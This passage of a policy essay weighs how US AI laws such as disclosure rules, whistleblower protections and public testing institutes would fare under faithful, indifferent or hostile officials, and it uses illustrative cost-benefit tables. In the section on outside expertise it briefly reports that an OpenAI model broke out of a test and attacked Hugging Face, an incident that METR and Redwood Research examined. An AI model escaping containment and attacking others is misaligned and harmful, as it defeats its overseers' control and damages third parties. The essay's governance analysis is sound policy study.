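In the worked example, the disclosure law was worth 40 under a controller certain to be faithful, but 27 with a 25% chance of an indifferent controller and a 15% chance of a hostile one. Of the 13 points lost, 12.25 were benefits that indifferent or hostile controllers failed to deliver, and 0.75 was added harm. Licensing lost 60 points, of which 22.5 were added harm. Lawmakers who want to improve a disclosure law should therefore worry more about officials who ignore it than about officials who abuse it.

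Publishing information helps when officials are indifferent, because researchers, journalists and rival companies can read a public framework even if no official does. A confidential incident report is useless if the official who receives it does nothing. Confidential reports can contain more detail, though, including information that would help an attacker if published.

Having two states enforce similar duties also helps. If each attorney general had an independent 25% chance of doing nothing, the chance that both did nothing would be about 6%. The true figure is probably higher, because both states have long elected Democrats to the post. Congress might remove this protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. If one federal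 agency took over enforcement, a single indifferent controller could end it everywhere.

Neither law offers much protection against a hostile president. Both exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so developers don't have to report the dangers of lawful federal uses of their models. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a president could use contracts to keep some safety information secret.

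### Whistleblowers and the 180-day route

Employees may know about a danger that their company has left out of its reports. Most American whistleblower laws protect private-sector workers only if they report a violation of the law, but releasing a dangerous model may be legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

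Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill would protect workers who report a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Workers could take their warning to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone at the company with authority to act on it. In June 2026 two of the sponsors proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

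A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not delayed it in bad faith, the worker could sue the employer in federal district court and ask for a jury. A worker who won would get the job back, with double the lost pay and other damages. Employers couldn't use a contract to take these rights away.

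Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* presents this route as a model for AI legislation. It calls for "user-agnostic" AI policy, which lawmakers design knowing that their allies won't always be in power. A law should keep working when a hostile administration runs part of the government, just as an aeroplane should be able to land safely after an engine fails. Under the whistleblower bill, a hostile Labor Department could stall a case for six months at most.

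The author admits that the department could instead issue a rushed or poorly justified decision before the 180 days ran out, though it would at least have to defend its position in public. The bill borrows its procedure from an aviation whistleblower law. Under that law, a worker can appeal the decision to a federal appeals court, but the court reviews the department's record and doesn't hold a new trial, so a rushed decision would deprive the worker of a jury.

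Congress could fix this by letting workers sue regardless of what the department decides. SB 53 lets some employees sue in state court without waiting for an agency, but it covers only those whose jobs include dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents. It also protects warnings about danger only when the risk is catastrophic, a much higher threshold than the federal bill's.

The 180-day route protects the worker's job but doesn't make anyone act on the warning, so a hostile regulator could ignore it. The worker could also tell a member of Congress from the opposition, who could publicise the warning but might not be able to make the company answer questions.

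The added harm from this kind of law is probably low, because every case depends on a worker coming forward. The main danger is that the records identify people. Under SB 53, California officials may pass employees' reports to the federal government. They must first consider trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the law doesn't list the employee's confidentiality. Lawmakers should add it, because information that identified people seemed to add the most harm in the historical cases of misuse.

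Whistleblower protection may even be more useful under a hostile government. A worker might reveal, for example, that a developer was illegally helping officials spy on the opposition.

### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI argue that governments should avoid strict AI rules for now while building the staff, sources of information and flexible legal authority they would need to act later. They think there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, and that governments need years to prepare. They therefore want governments to spend almost without limit, even on measures with a 95% chance of being wasted.

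In two of their replies to objections, Winter and Bullock accept that officials might misuse new authority, and they want Congress and the White House to oversee the agencies. White House oversight could restrain an overzealous agency, but it would make a hostile president more powerful.

They also take seriously the fear that a government could use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish opponents, so they don't recommend a major expansion of emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act. They suggest requiring officials to use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. They add that many measures help a government protect people without making it equally able to threaten them, and they think skill at testing models is quite unlikely to contribute to bad outcomes.

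They don't estimate the chance of a hostile government or the harm it would do. Their reply is also more persuasive for measures that provide information than for those that give an agency flexible authority. They would let an agency define which models count as frontier models, because a definition fixed by law soon goes out of date. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. This is a good reason to let the agency update the definition, but a hostile agency could rewrite it to cover a critic's model and exempt an ally's.

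The comparison with options is also imperfect. The owner of a financial option can let it expire, so they can lose no more than they paid for it. But a government can't ensure that its successors will leave a legal power unused, so a power it hoped never to use may have a negative value.

### Where to keep public expertise

CAISI, the federal testing institute, has already survived a change of president, a new name and a new mission. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the maximum Congress allowed for 2026. Its sponsor, Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it.

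A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, and a fixed purpose would make hostile control easier to recognise. But a president could still choose a compliant director or order the staff to stay silent, as officials reportedly did in June 2026. A law requiring CAISI to publish every result by a deadline, except for dangerous details, would be a stronger protection.

Testing can also become a way to block models. Leicht's *Locked Down* raises this concern about the June executive order that lets the government examine some models before release. Officials could delay a release by dragging out the tests, without formally refusing permission. An institute that tests models only after release couldn't do this, but it might find a danger too late.

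The Asterisk essay also proposes giving Congress its own technical experts. Congress had them at the Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when it stopped funding the office. A president can't order such an office to change its findings, so a hostile administration could make little use of it. Its main weakness is that Congress may not act on its advice. In September 2026, Congress had three AI bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

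The same author proposes a federally funded network of experts, based at the FTC, to help state attorneys general. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can dismiss the FTC's leaders at will, so a hostile one might cut off help to states suing the president's political allies. The network would be safer under an organisation run by the states.

Leicht wants much of the expertise to stay outside government. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined what went wrong at OpenAI after one of its models broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. If outside evaluators are better at testing than the intelligence agencies, officials will find it harder to argue that only those agencies can oversee AI.

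Leicht concedes that none of this is "government-proof" against a sufficiently hostile administration, which could classify the evaluators' results. Evaluators also need access from developers and may depend on them for money. Winter and Bullock point out that the leading proposals for private regulation still need a competent government office to supervise the private regulators. A hostile controller of that office could approve only compliant evaluators.

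The Asterisk essay's author admits that spreading expertise and authority in these ways can slow a future administration with good policies, and that some states will make bad ones. Suppose that dividing a regulator's authority cut its benefit under a faithful controller from 100 to 80 and its added harm under a hostile one from 400 to 200. The division would be worthwhile if the chance of a hostile controller were above about 9%. If that chance were 20% to 40%, as suggested for the United States, the author's preference for divided authority would be right, though a smaller reduction in harm could reverse that.

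### Information without anyone to act on it

The invented figures below apply the misuse discount to each goal, assuming a 30% chance that the controller is hostile and a 70% chance that it is faithful. They show the benefit from information alone, such as developers fixing flaws or customers avoiding a risky model, separately from the total benefit when officials can also act on what they learn.

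| | Benefit from information alone | Benefit if officials can act | Added harm | Value if nobody can act | Value if officials can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | 15 | 40 | 5 | 9 | 26.5 |
| Whistleblower protection | 5 | 25 | 2 | 2.9 | 16.9 |
| Public testing institute | 15 | 60 | 40 | −1.5 | 30 |
| Congressional technical office | 3 | 15 | 1 | 1.8 | 10.2 |
| Outside evaluators | 10 | 40 | 8 | 4.6 | 25.6 |

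The testing institute ranks first if officials can act and last if they can't. Its added harm might also be lower if they can't, since a biased test does the most damage when officials use it to justify a ban. If that harm fell from 40 to 20, the institute would be worth 4.5 even if officials couldn't act. The other goals have positive values in both cases, but they lose about two thirds to five sixths of their value when officials can't act.

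An analyst who scores each goal separately can overstate the value of information. Suppose a country is considering a disclosure law and a power to block models. Officials with the power but no reliable information would sometimes block the wrong models, so each measure makes the other more useful.

| | Benefit under a faithful controller | Added harm under a hostile one | Value at a 30% chance of a hostile controller |
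|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | 15 | 5 | 9 |
| Blocking power alone | 40 | 150 | −17 |
| Both | 100 | 155 | 23.5 |

Adding disclosure to the blocking power raises the benefit by 60. If the analyst credited all of that to disclosure, the law would appear to be worth 40.5 and the blocking power −17. Keeping the law and dropping the power because of those figures would leave the country with only 9, because most of disclosure's apparent value came from the blocking power, whose harm the analyst had counted under a different goal.

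Analysts can avoid this mistake by comparing whole packages. With these figures, both measures together are better than disclosure alone until the chance of a hostile controller reaches about 36%. Above that, disclosure alone is better, though the country gives up most of the benefit.

The figure of 40.5 would be correct if officials already had the power, because the country would then face the risk of misuse with or without the disclosure law. Officials in the United States already have part of that power, and in 2026 they used procurement and export laws against AI developers. But those laws are poorly suited to the purpose, and a faithful official might hesitate to apply them this way. The disclosure law's value is therefore probably between 9 and 40.5.

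Published information may also limit the misuse of existing powers, because outsiders can use it to check officials' reasons for restricting a model. If this scrutiny prevented 20 units of the harm a hostile government would otherwise do, the disclosure law would reduce harm overall, and its value would rise from 40.5 to 46.5. The gain would be smaller if the published material specified exactly which decisions pass review, since Peterson's model implies that such rules can help a later abuser.

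Disclosure can also have effects without a new regulator. Someone injured by an AI system could use a published risk assessment in court, and the prospect of paying damages might make developers more careful. But courts usually act after the injury, so lawsuits are a poor substitute for the power to stop a model that could cause a catastrophe. For each report a disclosure law requires, its designers should decide who outside the president's control would receive it and what that person could do to prevent the harm.
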